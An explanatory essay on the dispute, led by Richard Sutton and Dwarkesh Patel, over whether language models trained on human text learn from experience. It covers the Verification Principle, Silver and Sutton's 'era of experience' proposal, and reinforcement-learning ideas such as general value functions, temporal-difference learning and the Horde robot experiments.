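# Does predicting human text count as learning from experience?

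## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Engineers train these networks on enormous collections of writing, nearly all of it by people. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, uses "experience" more strictly than everyday speech does, to mean what an agent observes, does and receives as reward while interacting with its environment. Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns to predict human writing is learning from experience in any important sense, or only copying people who learned that way.

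In September 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and joint winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argued the point with Dwarkesh Patel on Patel's podcast. In their interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that a network able to imitate trillions of words of internet text must have built a model of the world. Sutton disagreed, saying that a model of the world would make it possible to predict what will happen, while language models can only predict what a person would say. He later added that nothing surprises these systems, and that they do not change when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. Patel objected, "Isn't that literally what next token prediction is?", meaning a guess about what comes next, followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the system should say, which makes it an action, not what the world gives back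 in response.

They did not settle the dispute, and others have taken each side. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, has drawn the same contrast between human data and experience, most recently in a Heidelberg lecture that Physics World covered. On the other side, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued that language models are less like animals that grow up through experience than like ghosts distilled from human writing, and that improving them is a legitimate path. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of...* calls this the best-known counter-case. In July 2026, Sutton acted on his view by founding a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning while they run, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

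The answer bears on whether scaling up language models is a general method of learning or an effective way of copying human knowledge that will stall when the supply of human text stops growing. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that general methods had won out during seventy years of AI research. In an August 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made enormous use of computation and were then limited by the finite size of the internet.

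### How engineers train a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. If the text so far is "Heavy rain will reach Leeds on", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might assign a fair amount to "Saturday", a little to "the" and almost none to "cheese".

Pretraining is the first and longest phase. The training program takes a document from the corpus, has the network assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and compares them with the token that comes next in the document. It then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this process trillions of times as it moves through the text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token in the document.

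Networks can learn more than spelling and grammar from predicting text. In an early case, Alec Radford at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis, he found that he had also unintentionally built a state-of-the-art detector of whether a review was favourable. Angry and happy reviewers go on to write different things, so a network that can tell them apart predicts better.

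A pretrained network continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on human preferences, usually through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request and choose the best one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the score it gives each answer is the reward used to train the first network further.

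In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the paper that gave Sutton's side much of its vocabulary, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that these raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. They call this human prejudgement and contrast it with *grounded reward*, a signal that measures what an action did in its environment. People can supply either one. A cookery expert who reads a recipe and marks it out of ten is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton add that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people make up a good part of that experience. Learning can therefore involve people, or even human language, and still count as learning from experience, as long as the learner acts and then finds out what happened as a result.

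The newest phase, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the rater with an automatic check. The network attempts a mathematics problem whose answer the developers know, or writes a program that must pass a set of tests. It produces its own solution, with no document supplying the correct next token, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Silver and Sutton's favourite example, AlphaProof, is a similar system. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working against a program that checks each step.

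Commercial systems of 2026 have typically been through all of these phases, so "language model" can refer to either the pretrained network or the finished product. A criticism that closely fits the pretrained network may fit the finished product badly. This is one of Patel's main complaints in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he writes that Sutton's arguments from first principles are not strictly accurate for models that have had a good deal of reinforcement learning since pretraining.

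### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning starts with an agent rather than a corpus. The agent senses something, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that defines what it is trying to achieve. Its action affects what it senses next, and the cycle continues as long as the agent runs. Sutton uses "experience" to mean this stream of sensations, actions, and rewards. Different agents can have different rewards. In chess, the reward is for winning the game; for a squirrel, Sutton suggests, it might have to do with getting nuts.

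Three parts of such an agent come up repeatedly in the dispute. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The *value function* predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation, which lets the agent learn before it knows the final result. For example, when a chess program captures a piece, its predicted chance of winning rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the capture. The *transition model* predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. Sutton's example from the interview is his host's knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton, which involves almost no physics but still consists of beliefs about the consequences of actions.

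Sutton reserves the word "model" for this last component, which often leads to misunderstanding. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report on his July 2026 lecture in Shanghai, he called it an abuse of the word to apply it to a mere neural network. He said a model ought to answer something like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" Most of the field uses "model" for the whole network, and "world model" for any internal structure that represents how some domain is arranged and how it changes. Patel was using this looser meaning when he said that language models have excellent world models, and Sutton was using the stricter one when he denied it.

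### What "ground truth" can mean

The most important term in the interview was "ground truth", which generally means whatever a prediction or choice is finally checked against. At least three things could fit that definition, and the example of a weather report shows how they differ.

On Thursday a forecaster writes, "Heavy rain will reach Leeds on Saturday." The page is later added to a training corpus. When the network predicts the word after "Heavy", training checks its prediction against the *recorded token*, which is the next word on the page, "rain". If Saturday turns out dry, the recorded token is still "rain", so a network that gave most of its probability to "rain" has predicted the text well even though the forecast was wrong.

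The forecaster can check what she wrote against the *observed outcome*, which is how much water the gauge in Leeds collects on Saturday. She can then change her methods.

A farmer who reads the forecast and spends Friday bringing in his hay gets a *reward*, in the loose sense of a result that is better or worse for him. His reward depends on the weather, but also on what he did and what he wanted, so nobody could work it out from the rain gauge alone. If it pours, he has saved a crop, while his neighbour, who has no hay out and a half-empty reservoir, is glad of the water.

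A recorded token can reflect an observed outcome. If Sunday's newspaper prints the sentence "Leeds stayed dry on Saturday", the token "dry" is there because of the weather someone observed. A large corpus contains many such sentences, but also many forecasts, lies and novels. How much a network can learn about outcomes from this mixed record is an open question, and much of the case for language models depends on the answer.

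With these meanings separated, the September exchange looks less like a contradiction. Patel's reply about next-token prediction concerns the recorded token. It is correct, because in pretraining the network makes a prediction that can be wrong, and the error changes the weights. Sutton was talking about two other things. He first said that in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever gets reward, and that language models have no equivalent. He then turned to the observed outcome, which he called an even simpler case, where you predict what will happen and then see what happens. Both of Sutton's denials could still hold even if everything Patel claimed about recorded tokens is true.

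"Next token" also changes meaning. During pretraining, the next token is already in the document and the network predicts it. When someone uses the finished system, the token the network produces becomes the next one. Patel's description fits pretraining, while Sutton's fits use of the finished system, where the output is something the system does. Sutton would add that the training data also record what a person did in a given situation, so even in pretraining the network is learning what to do by example. That description is defensible, but it does not rule out prediction.

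Patel later gave up part of this position. In a follow-up, he answers "Agreed" to the objection that a recorded token only reveals what a human was likely to say, and he uses "ground truth" for tests such as solving olympiad problems and producing working software, where the reward comes from a check. His remaining disagreement with Sutton is about whether imitation gives a network a useful start on learning from such checks. Patel thinks it obviously does, because nobody could have trained a network from scratch to pass them.

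### Five charges

Sutton's criticism contains at least five separate charges. He tends to make them all at once, in conversation, and his opponents tend to answer whichever they find weakest.

1. Wrong object of prediction. A language model learns what people would write, and Sutton denies that this amounts to learning what will happen. People have models of the world; the network, on his account, mimics people.

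2. No action. During pretraining the text arrives in the same order whatever the network predicts. "Tokens come at you," as Sutton put it to Patel, and predicting them does not influence them. The network never tries something to see what it does. Silver and Sutton accept that this is changing as systems begin to run code and operate computers.

3. No goal. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal. Sutton would not have it, on the ground that a goal has to concern some change in the world and accurate prediction changes nothing outside the predictor.

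4. No correction after deployment. Once a company releases a language model, people talk to it all day and, in Sutton's words to Sequoia Capital, "the weights never change". Patel largely accepts this one. He points out that most of the computation goes into running these systems, and that they learn nothing lasting while they run. What they can do is adapt to material within a single conversation, and he thinks Sutton gives that too little credit.

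5. No notion of being wrong. If nothing defines the right thing to say, then nothing the system says can be a mistake by its own lights, and it has no way to sort its good ideas from its bad ones. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models* reports that in June 2026 he drew a large conclusion from this: generative AI is incapable of real discovery, because the underlying models imitate their training data and cannot evaluate their own outputs.

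The charges need separate answers because a system can avoid one and still face another. A network trained on barometer readings instead of text would be predicting the weather itself, so the first charge would not apply, but it would have no more influence on the weather than a language model has on its corpus. A language model that has learned to write programs by running them against tests has acted and had a goal, but its weights may still be as fixed after release as any other model's.

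## Why does Sutton say that language models have no ground truth?

In November 2001, when the best-known AI systems were chess programs and hand-built databases, Sutton wrote two short notes arguing that an AI must be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly. Much of what he told Patel in 2025 applies that argument to language models.

### The Verification Principle

Sutton (2001) proposed in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI can acquire and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. He called this the Verification Principle. If the system can't check its own knowledge, people have to, and the system can't grow larger than they can monitor and understand. His maxim for this was "Never program anything bigger than your head".

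A system can meet this standard in part. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose its moves by searching through possible replies and counter-replies. The search let it check, without a programmer's help, whether a move led to a good position. But Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it used a formula tuned by people to score the positions where the search stopped. It had no way to find out if that formula was wrong. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's champion backgammon program, could check its own scoring. It learned from its own games, adjusting its estimate of a position when play went better or worse than predicted.

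Game programs like these are given the effects of each move, which is reasonable when a programmer can write down what every legal move does. Sutton pointed out that nobody can do this for ordinary life. His examples included whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes her a bagel, and how long it will take to drive to work.

His main target was Cyc, Doug Lenat's long-running project to enter common sense into a database by hand. Such a database can hold the statement "Birds have wings", but it has no way to check whether they do. In a companion note, Sutton (2001) explains that builders accept this because adding knowledge is easier than verifying it, so they add a lot of it unverified. Typing that there is a book on the table takes a moment, while checking it means seeing the book, reaching for it and feeling it in the hand.

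The same note makes a distinction that is easy to miss. Suppose a robot has a camera and a detector that fires when a chair is in view. Sutton calls this knowledge *grounded*, because it is tied to sensation, but the robot still depends on people to say which things were chairs. Now give the robot routines for trying to sit and a way of measuring whether it has succeeded. It can try various objects, find out which of them work as seats, and correct its own detector. A robot without such a test might label something a doorway, fail to get through it, and go on labelling similar things doorways until an engineer stepped in. Connecting a language model to a camera would therefore not, by itself, satisfy Sutton. (The "grounded reward" of his later paper with Silver is a stronger notion, since it measures what an action did.)

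Nobody types facts into a language model one by one, as people did with Cyc, but Sutton thinks both depend on people for upkeep. He told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people trained it a lot after pretraining, made sure it was right, and then froze it. In a lecture at MIT that May, he again said that an intelligent agent has to be able to tell that it is doing well, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

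### From no goal to no prior knowledge

In the 2025 interview, Patel gave a common defence of pretraining. He said that imitating people gives a network a good *prior*, a stock of reasonable ways to approach a problem. When trial-and-error training begins, the network then gets some answers right and can be rewarded for them.

Sutton did not reply that the prior was a poor one. He said it could not be a prior at all. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what the truth is, so there has to be a truth for it to be about, and he could find none in the way language models are set up. With the steps he left implicit filled in, his argument runs like this:

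1. A system that is to keep its knowledge correct without people must be able to check it during its normal interaction with the world. This is the Verification Principle applied to an agent in use. It is partly a matter of definition, since a system that cannot check its knowledge needs someone else to do it. The claim that systems maintained by people stay brittle and limited in size is empirical, and Sutton drew it from the expert systems and databases of his time.

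2. An action is right if it gets reward, and a prediction is right if the predicted thing happens. These are definitions. In an interview that AIhub published, Sutton said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

3. A language model has no goal. This premise mixes a definition with a claim of fact. By Sutton's definition, next-token prediction does not count, since it changes nothing in the world. Whether later training gives a particular system a goal in his sense is a factual question, and he allowed in the same interview that systems set to find mathematical proofs do have one.

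4. A language model makes no prediction about what will follow from what it says. Patel objected that you can simply ask it what the user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that it would answer that question well, but denied that this was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the system will not change if the user replies differently. Whether it changes is a matter of fact. That it must change in order to have predicted anything is part of Sutton's definition of prediction.

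5. With neither a goal nor a prediction of this kind, nothing in normal use makes one thing the right thing for a language model to say. This follows from the definitions of a right action and a right prediction.

6. Prior knowledge is an early estimate of something that the learner can later check. This is a definition, and fairly close to the way statisticians use "prior".

7. So what a language model takes from human text is not prior knowledge, and it is the wrong starting point for an agent that learns from experience.

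If one accepts the definitions, Sutton's argument supports the first half of that conclusion, that pretraining does not supply a standard of success. The second half does not follow, because the argument leaves open how useful pretraining is once something else supplies a standard. Sutton told Patel that reinforcement learning has room for prior knowledge, including knowledge that people provide, because reward defines the right thing to do and the agent can check the advice against it. If engineers give a pretrained network a task with a reward and let it practise, the habits it picked up from human text become first guesses that it can keep or correct according to the reward.

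When Patel asked why experience could not be added to a language model, Sutton turned to history. He said of starting with human knowledge, "There's never any reason why that has to be bad," but in practice it always had been. People became locked into the approach, and methods that scaled better overtook them. He said he was speculating about the psychology. This is a reasonable argument about how research communities behave, but it does not show that a network trained on human text cannot go on to learn from experience. Sutton himself, when Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still apply after AI reaches human level, called it an observation about the past seventy years that need not apply to the next seventy.

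### Welcome to the Era of Experience

Five months before that interview, Silver and Sutton had described their alternative in a paper that divides recent AI into periods. In the first, agents such as AlphaZero mastered games and other simulated tasks with clear rewards, but did not progress to open-ended problems. Training on human text and images then made AI much more general. They argue that AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself in the process, and they think it is time to restore that ability.

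They give two reasons for thinking that human data will not be enough. The first, an empirical claim, is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human-made data that could improve a strong system. The second is that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are not in the existing data. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't by itself show that human data is insufficient, because a system might still derive a new theorem from old ones. AlphaProof went beyond its human examples, though it had a proof checker to practise against.

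The first change they propose is that agents should live in long *streams* of experience. An assistant that starts afresh with each conversation carries over little or nothing from the last one. A health agent connected to someone's wearable devices could follow their sleep and activity for months, see whether its advice had helped, and adapt. The length of the stream matters for ground truth because many outcomes, such as whether a training plan makes the user fitter, can't be known by the end of a chat.

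Sutton also wants learning to happen in use because of what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents, so nobody can give an agent all the knowledge it needs beforehand. He told Patel that a new employee becomes useful by learning the quirks of particular colleagues and clients, which no training corpus could have contained.

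The second change is that agents should act more freely, by running code, operating computers or controlling laboratory equipment, instead of only exchanging text with a user.

The third concerns rewards. Silver and Sutton think human prejudgement limits what an agent can learn. If the agent finds a strategy that is better than the human rater realises, the rater marks it down and training makes the agent less likely to use it. Signals from the environment don't impose this limit. A language tutor could learn from its pupil's exam results, and a system looking for stronger materials could learn from measurements of tensile strength.

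Nobody wants an assistant that maximises a single number such as heart rate or exam marks, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward with two levels. A neural network would take the user's request, say "improve my fitness", and combine suitable signals, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps taken, into a reward. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and those reports would adjust how the network combined the signals. People would still judge the agent, but by what its advice had done for them.

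The last change is to the way agents reason, which the paper illustrates with a thought experiment. An agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits living in things. With the texts of 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, with those of 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and with those of 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got from each stage to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. According to the paper, an agent that cannot do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Silver gave a shorter version of the argument in an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, where he said that a language model released into a world that believed the earth was flat would remain a convinced flat-earther.

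The example works well against training on expert answers, because training that treats those answers as correct can't correct an error that every expert shares. It works less well against training on everything a society has written down, because old texts contain observations as well as doctrines, and the two sometimes conflict. Aristotle argued for a round earth partly from the curved shadow that the earth casts on the moon during an eclipse, so a library that held reports of eclipses would have held evidence against a flat earth. Whether a network trained on that library would learn anything from the evidence is a separate question, and the thought experiment simply assumes an answer to it.

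### Novel or good, but not both

By June 2026, Sutton had shifted his emphasis from knowledge to discovery. He opened *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics, with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of work both novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good.

Sutton thinks this describes generative AI, by which he means systems that learn from examples to produce similar things. He argues that the quality of their output comes from the training data, and any novelty comes from the system's random choices among possible continuations. He sees no harm in this for many uses, such as summarizing a document, where the user doesn't want anything new added.

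Sutton defines discovery as a process with three steps. *Variation* produces many possibilities, *evaluation* finds out which of them work, and *selective retention* keeps the best. He sees the same process in natural selection, the scientific method and ordinary trial-and-error learning. A language model can supply the variation, since it will write a hundred different answers to the same question. According to Sutton, it has no way of evaluating them as it runs, because learning from examples did not give it one. Sometimes the user does the evaluation, for instance by asking for twenty pictures and keeping one. To discover things on its own, a machine needs an objective it can apply itself, such as checkmate or a valid proof.

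The variation also has to be partly blind. A good scientist does not choose theories at random, but if she already knew which one was right, confirming it would not be a discovery.

Sutton says in the talk that generative AI's output is never novel and good at the same time. His three steps support only the weaker claim that the system cannot tell which of its novel outputs are good. He concedes that a valuable novelty can turn up when he remarks that a novelty whose value goes unrecognised "flickers away and is lost". One could test the weaker claim by having a network rank its own attempts and comparing the ranking with an independent check.

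He then lists AI systems that have made discoveries, including AlphaGo, with its famous move 37; AlphaZero; the protein-structure program AlphaFold; AlphaProof; the simulated racing driver GT Sophy; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a language model. Sutton acknowledges that some language models now have additions that make them more than generative AI, and says that his criticism applies only to the extent that a system relies on learning from examples. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* therefore reads the talk as a criticism of "ordinary" generative AI, and adds that it is unclear how far such additions can take a system beyond games, programming and other tasks with a clear test.

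This list is a problem for the argument about prior knowledge, because AlphaGo drew on human play, AlphaProof began with human proofs, and Claude Code's underlying model began with human text. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo precisely by doing without human knowledge, which suggests that a human starting point can hold a system back. But if all three systems on the list made real discoveries, a human starting point does not rule discovery out.

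AlphaFold is a difficult case for another reason. Its developers used supervised learning, training it mainly on protein structures that laboratories had already determined, yet it gave biologists many structures they did not have. Either supervised learning can sometimes produce results that are both novel and good, or the evaluation came from outside the program, when scientists tested its predictions.

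### Where the position has moved

The 2025 paper and the interview that followed it are hard to reconcile. Silver and Sutton wrote in April that today's technology, with the right algorithms, was already "a sufficiently powerful foundation" for the breakthroughs they had in mind. In September Sutton told Patel that language models, by trying to do without a goal, were "starting in the wrong place". Taking "technology" to mean neural networks and reinforcement learning in general may not fully reconcile them, because Silver and Sutton also wrote that the move to experience may already have begun "even for the large language models", and they wanted to combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the generality that human data brought. Silver has since taken the stricter position in his own work. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by an investor in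 his new company, says that the company will use no pretraining and no human data.

Sutton's interviews also differ from the paper on what counts as learning. A footnote in the paper says that an agent may adapt "by any means", such as changing the network's weights or responding to feedback in its input. Sutton counts only changes to the weights. If the footnote is right, a language model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else has learned something from experience, even though it will have forgotten it by the next session.

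Sutton has become more conciliatory about prior knowledge. He told Sequoia Capital in August 2026 that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that they had been enemies only in practice. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, went further in the same conversation. He said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and the one big disagreement was that they do not let the network learn afterwards. That position is much milder than the claim that pretraining gives a network nothing that could count as prior knowledge. Javed would still train a new network from scratch rather than keep today's, using algorithms that also learn how to keep learning.

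Sutton has also raised his estimate of how much of intelligence is language. In 2025 he called language "a small veneer on the surface" of human intelligence. In the August 2026 conversation he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". The summary on Sequoia Capital's page attributes that share to language models themselves, but in the transcript Sutton is talking about the fluent use of language. He complained that people treat this part as if it were all of intelligence.

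## What counts as knowledge gained from experience in reinforcement learning?

Sutton's criticism of language models rests on a theory of knowledge. In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, he writes that "to know is to predict experience". He adds that supervised learning does not involve experience, because it uses special training data.

Mark Ring, one of Sutton's collaborators, illustrates the theory in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) with the statement "my keys are in my pocket". He argues that believing this is the same as predicting that you will feel keys if you put your hand in your pocket, and he hypothesizes that all knowledge works this way. He also uses this hypothesis to explain a weakness of Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense whose website once asked visitors to confirm that most canes are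 heavier than most bed pillows. People can answer without having read the fact or weighed anything, and Ring thinks they do so by imagining what would happen if they picked the objects up.

### General value functions

An ordinary value function predicts how much reward an agent will receive. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, point out that the same mathematics works for any signal the agent can sense, such as the reading of a light sensor or the temperature of a motor. They call the result a *general value function*, or GVF. It has four parts:

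- a *policy*, the way of behaving that the prediction is about;
- a *signal* to be added up over time;
- a *continuation factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the prediction reaches;
- a *state*, the situation from which the agent makes the prediction.

Written out, the value of a state s is

v(s) = E[ C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + … ]

C₁ is the signal one step from now, C₂ is the signal two steps from now, and so on. γ₁ is the continuation factor when the agent arrives at the next state. E is the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts in s and follows the policy. A factor of 0 ends the sum, and a factor of 1 continues it at full weight. If the factor is always 0.8, each later signal counts for less, and the prediction covers roughly the next five steps.

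Different choices give different questions about the same events. In a board game, a signal of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss gives the usual value function. A signal of 1 on every move, with the sum ending when the game does, predicts how many more moves the game will last. Sutton and colleagues also imagine a racing driver's spouse, who cares less about when the race ends than about when the driver will be home for dinner, and so would end the sum there. (Their own definition has a separate term for a final payment when the sum ends. It can be folded into the signal.)

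The agent only ever has an estimate, V, of the true value. It computes V from its sensor readings and perhaps from a summary of what has happened so far. On this theory, V is a piece of knowledge, and it is accurate to the extent that it matches the true value, so nobody has to interpret a symbol to say what would make it right.

### Learning from the next prediction

An agent can check its estimate of total reward by following the policy to the end of the episode and comparing the estimate with the reward it received. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton described in 1988, lets the agent start correcting the estimate after one step.

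Let G₀ be the total that the agent is trying to predict, counted from now. Taking out the common factor γ₁ gives

G₀ = C₁ + γ₁(C₂ + γ₂C₃ + …) = C₁ + γ₁G₁

where G₁ is the same total counted from the next step. The agent doesn't know G₁ yet, but once it reaches the next state, s′, it has an estimate of it, V(s′). It can therefore compare its old prediction with one that includes a step of fresh evidence. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

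δ = C₁ + γ₁V(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size, α, sets how far it moves.

Suppose a robot must predict how many time steps it will take to bump into a wall if it drives straight ahead. The policy is "always drive forward". The signal is 1 on every step, so its sum is the number of steps. The continuation factor is 1 until the bump sensor fires and 0 when it does. The robot's distance sensor distinguishes three positions, which are in fact three, two and one steps from the wall. The robot's predictions all start at 0, and α is 0.5.

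On the first drive, the robot moves from the far position to the middle one. One step has passed and the prediction at the middle position is 0, so the new estimate for the far position is 1 + 0 = 1. The old prediction was 0, so the robot raises it by half the error of 1, to 0.5. The same happens at the middle position. From the near position, the robot hits the wall, which ends the sum, so the new estimate there is exactly 1 and the prediction again rises to 0.5.

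On the second drive the target for the far position is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The error is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the prediction rises to 1.0. The predictions develop like this:

| After drive | Far (truth: 3) | Middle (truth: 2) | Near (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The early targets are wrong, since the prediction at the far position is first pulled towards 1 when the right answer is 3. They improve because the bump corrects the prediction at the near position, which then corrects the one at the middle position, which in turn corrects the one at the far position. An engineer chose the question and fitted the bump sensor, but nobody told the robot how far it was from the wall.

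### A robot with many predictions

Sutton and colleagues tried a version of this on the Critterbot, a robot that could drive into walls for hours without damaging itself. Their architecture, Horde, consists of many small learners called demons, each with its own GVF. One demon used the robot's front infrared sensor to predict the time to an obstacle, and its predictions were close to the actual times. Another predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. The researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, and then to a wooden floor. After each move, the demon's predictions adjusted to the new stopping time.

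A robot may have to answer questions about many ways of behaving, though it can only do one thing at a time. In the obstacle test, the question was about driving forward without a break, but the robot alternated between driving forward, reversing and resting. Learning about one policy while following another is called *off-policy learning*. The algorithm weights each step by the probability of the action under the policy being learned about, divided by its probability under the policy the robot was following. For example, if a robot picks one of five actions at random while learning about always driving forward, each forward step gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and any other step gets 0. The robot can therefore learn from short runs of relevant behaviour, even if it never follows the policy to the end.

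When a system has to generalise between similar situations, the estimates from ordinary temporal-difference learning may grow without limit instead of settling. To prevent this, Sutton and others developed *gradient* temporal-difference methods from 2008 onwards, which use a second set of weights to correct the updates.

With these methods, eight demons learned at once from a robot that was spinning at random. Each had to learn to turn in a way that maximised a different sensor reading, and after 100,000 steps all eight did so nearly as well as possible. A single demon controlling the robot itself needed about 25,000 steps to learn one of these skills. In another test, a demon learned while the robot wandered near a bright light for eight and a half hours. When the researchers then gave that demon control, the robot typically turned and drove straight to the light.

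The 2011 experiments measured results with at most eight demons at a time, and each needed its own settings. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2018) tested whether the approach worked on a larger scale. They describe an earlier study in which a robot learned thousands of predictions about a single policy and updated them ten times a second. Their accuracy was close to the best that could be calculated from the stored data. The abstract of Sutton's NeurIPS talk, *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, reports a similar number of predictions, some reaching tens of seconds ahead.

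For the off-policy test, the researchers combined 53 sensors, five constant actions and three time spans to produce 795 questions. The sensors included ones for light, heat, magnetic fields, acceleration, motor current and battery voltage. A typical question was what a given sensor would read over the next half second if the robot kept turning clockwise. The robot spent 7.3 hours in a two-metre pen. For about half of that time, it moved largely at random while a laptop updated the predictions ten times a second. The other half was used for tests. Every few seconds, the robot paused its random movement and its learning and followed one of the five actions, so that the researchers could compare the predictions with what happened.

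The researchers measured accuracy as the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions failed to explain, so always guessing the average would score 1.0. The mean score over all the questions was below 1.0, which they interpreted as explaining a substantial part of the variation. This is a modest standard, because the predictions only have to do better than a constant guess.

They then gave the robot a thousand questions about a thousand randomly generated policies. Testing its predictions directly was impractical because checking one two-second prediction would have taken more than thirty seconds of driving. Instead, they used an error estimate that the learning algorithm computes as it runs, which had risen and fallen with the results of real tests in an earlier run. The estimate fell over seven hours.

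A robot can learn many facts about its own sensors without labels. Most of these facts concern the next second or two, so they are very different from a prediction about whether Leslie will be in her office.

### From a touch sensor to a floor plan

In his paper, Ring tries to show how such predictions could add up to more abstract knowledge. He imagines a robot with a camera that sees a narrow wedge in front of it and a finger with a touch sensor at its tip. The robot can roll forwards or backwards, turn 30 degrees either way, or extend its finger. The camera's pixels arrive in scrambled order, and nothing in the program identifies them as pixels. Each layer of the robot's knowledge consists of predictions about the layers below.

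| Layer | What the robot predicts | Roughly, in everyday terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the touch sensor will fire if it extends its finger | Something in front |
| 2 | What the first prediction would be after one turn left or right | Something just to one side |
| 3 | The same for all twelve clock directions | What is within reach |
| 4 | Whether it can turn on the spot until it faces something it can touch | Being next to something |
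| 5 | How many steps it must roll before that becomes likely | Distance to an obstacle |
| 6 | That distance in all twelve directions | Obstacles all around |
| 7 | How far it can roll while something stays close at its side | A wall alongside |
| 8 | How many steps it would take to reach such a place | Distance to a wall |
| 9 | The number of forward steps to a wall in each direction | A map of the walls |
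| 10 | Combinations of those distances, such as a wall close by on all four sides | A room, its centre, a hallway |
| 11 | Something close on both sides, and a room a short roll ahead | A doorway |
| 12 | Which rooms it can reach from which others | A kitchen, a floor plan, a house |

The third layer already lets the robot keep track of a wall its camera can no longer see. As the robot turns away, it can pass its prediction for "straight ahead" on to the next clock direction. If someone removes an obstacle behind the robot, its map of distances will be wrong until it turns round, sees the gap and revises its predictions. Every entry in the table, including the kitchen, ultimately depends on whether one touch sensor would fire after some sequence of movements.

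Ring built all the layers by hand, sketched the last one only briefly, and assumed a perfect learning algorithm with as much experience as it needed. He says it is still an open question how an agent should choose which predictions to make. His thought experiment is good evidence that predictions of sensation can express what a room or a doorway is, at least for a simple robot. It gives no evidence that a real agent would find these predictions among all those it could make, or learn each layer well enough to support the next.

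### Accurate and useless

Two papers from the University of Alberta, where Sutton works, address that second difficulty. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, start from the traditional philosophical view that knowledge is justified, true belief. They accept that a small error can show that a prediction is true, but deny that it is enough to justify the prediction, because a random guess can be exactly right once. Averaging the error over more situations helps, but an agent meets only some of the situations it might meet, and nothing in the world determines which ones should count.

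One example uses recordings of a person controlling a robotic arm. Two learners predicted the elbow's angle over roughly the next two and a half seconds, using the same algorithm but encoding the input differently. One learner's prediction rose and fell before the angle did. The other learner's output only followed the angle and so predicted nothing, yet it had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

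The example shows that the more accurate of two imperfect predictions can be less useful. A perfect prediction would have been more useful than either, but an agent of any realistic size will have only imperfect predictions to choose from.

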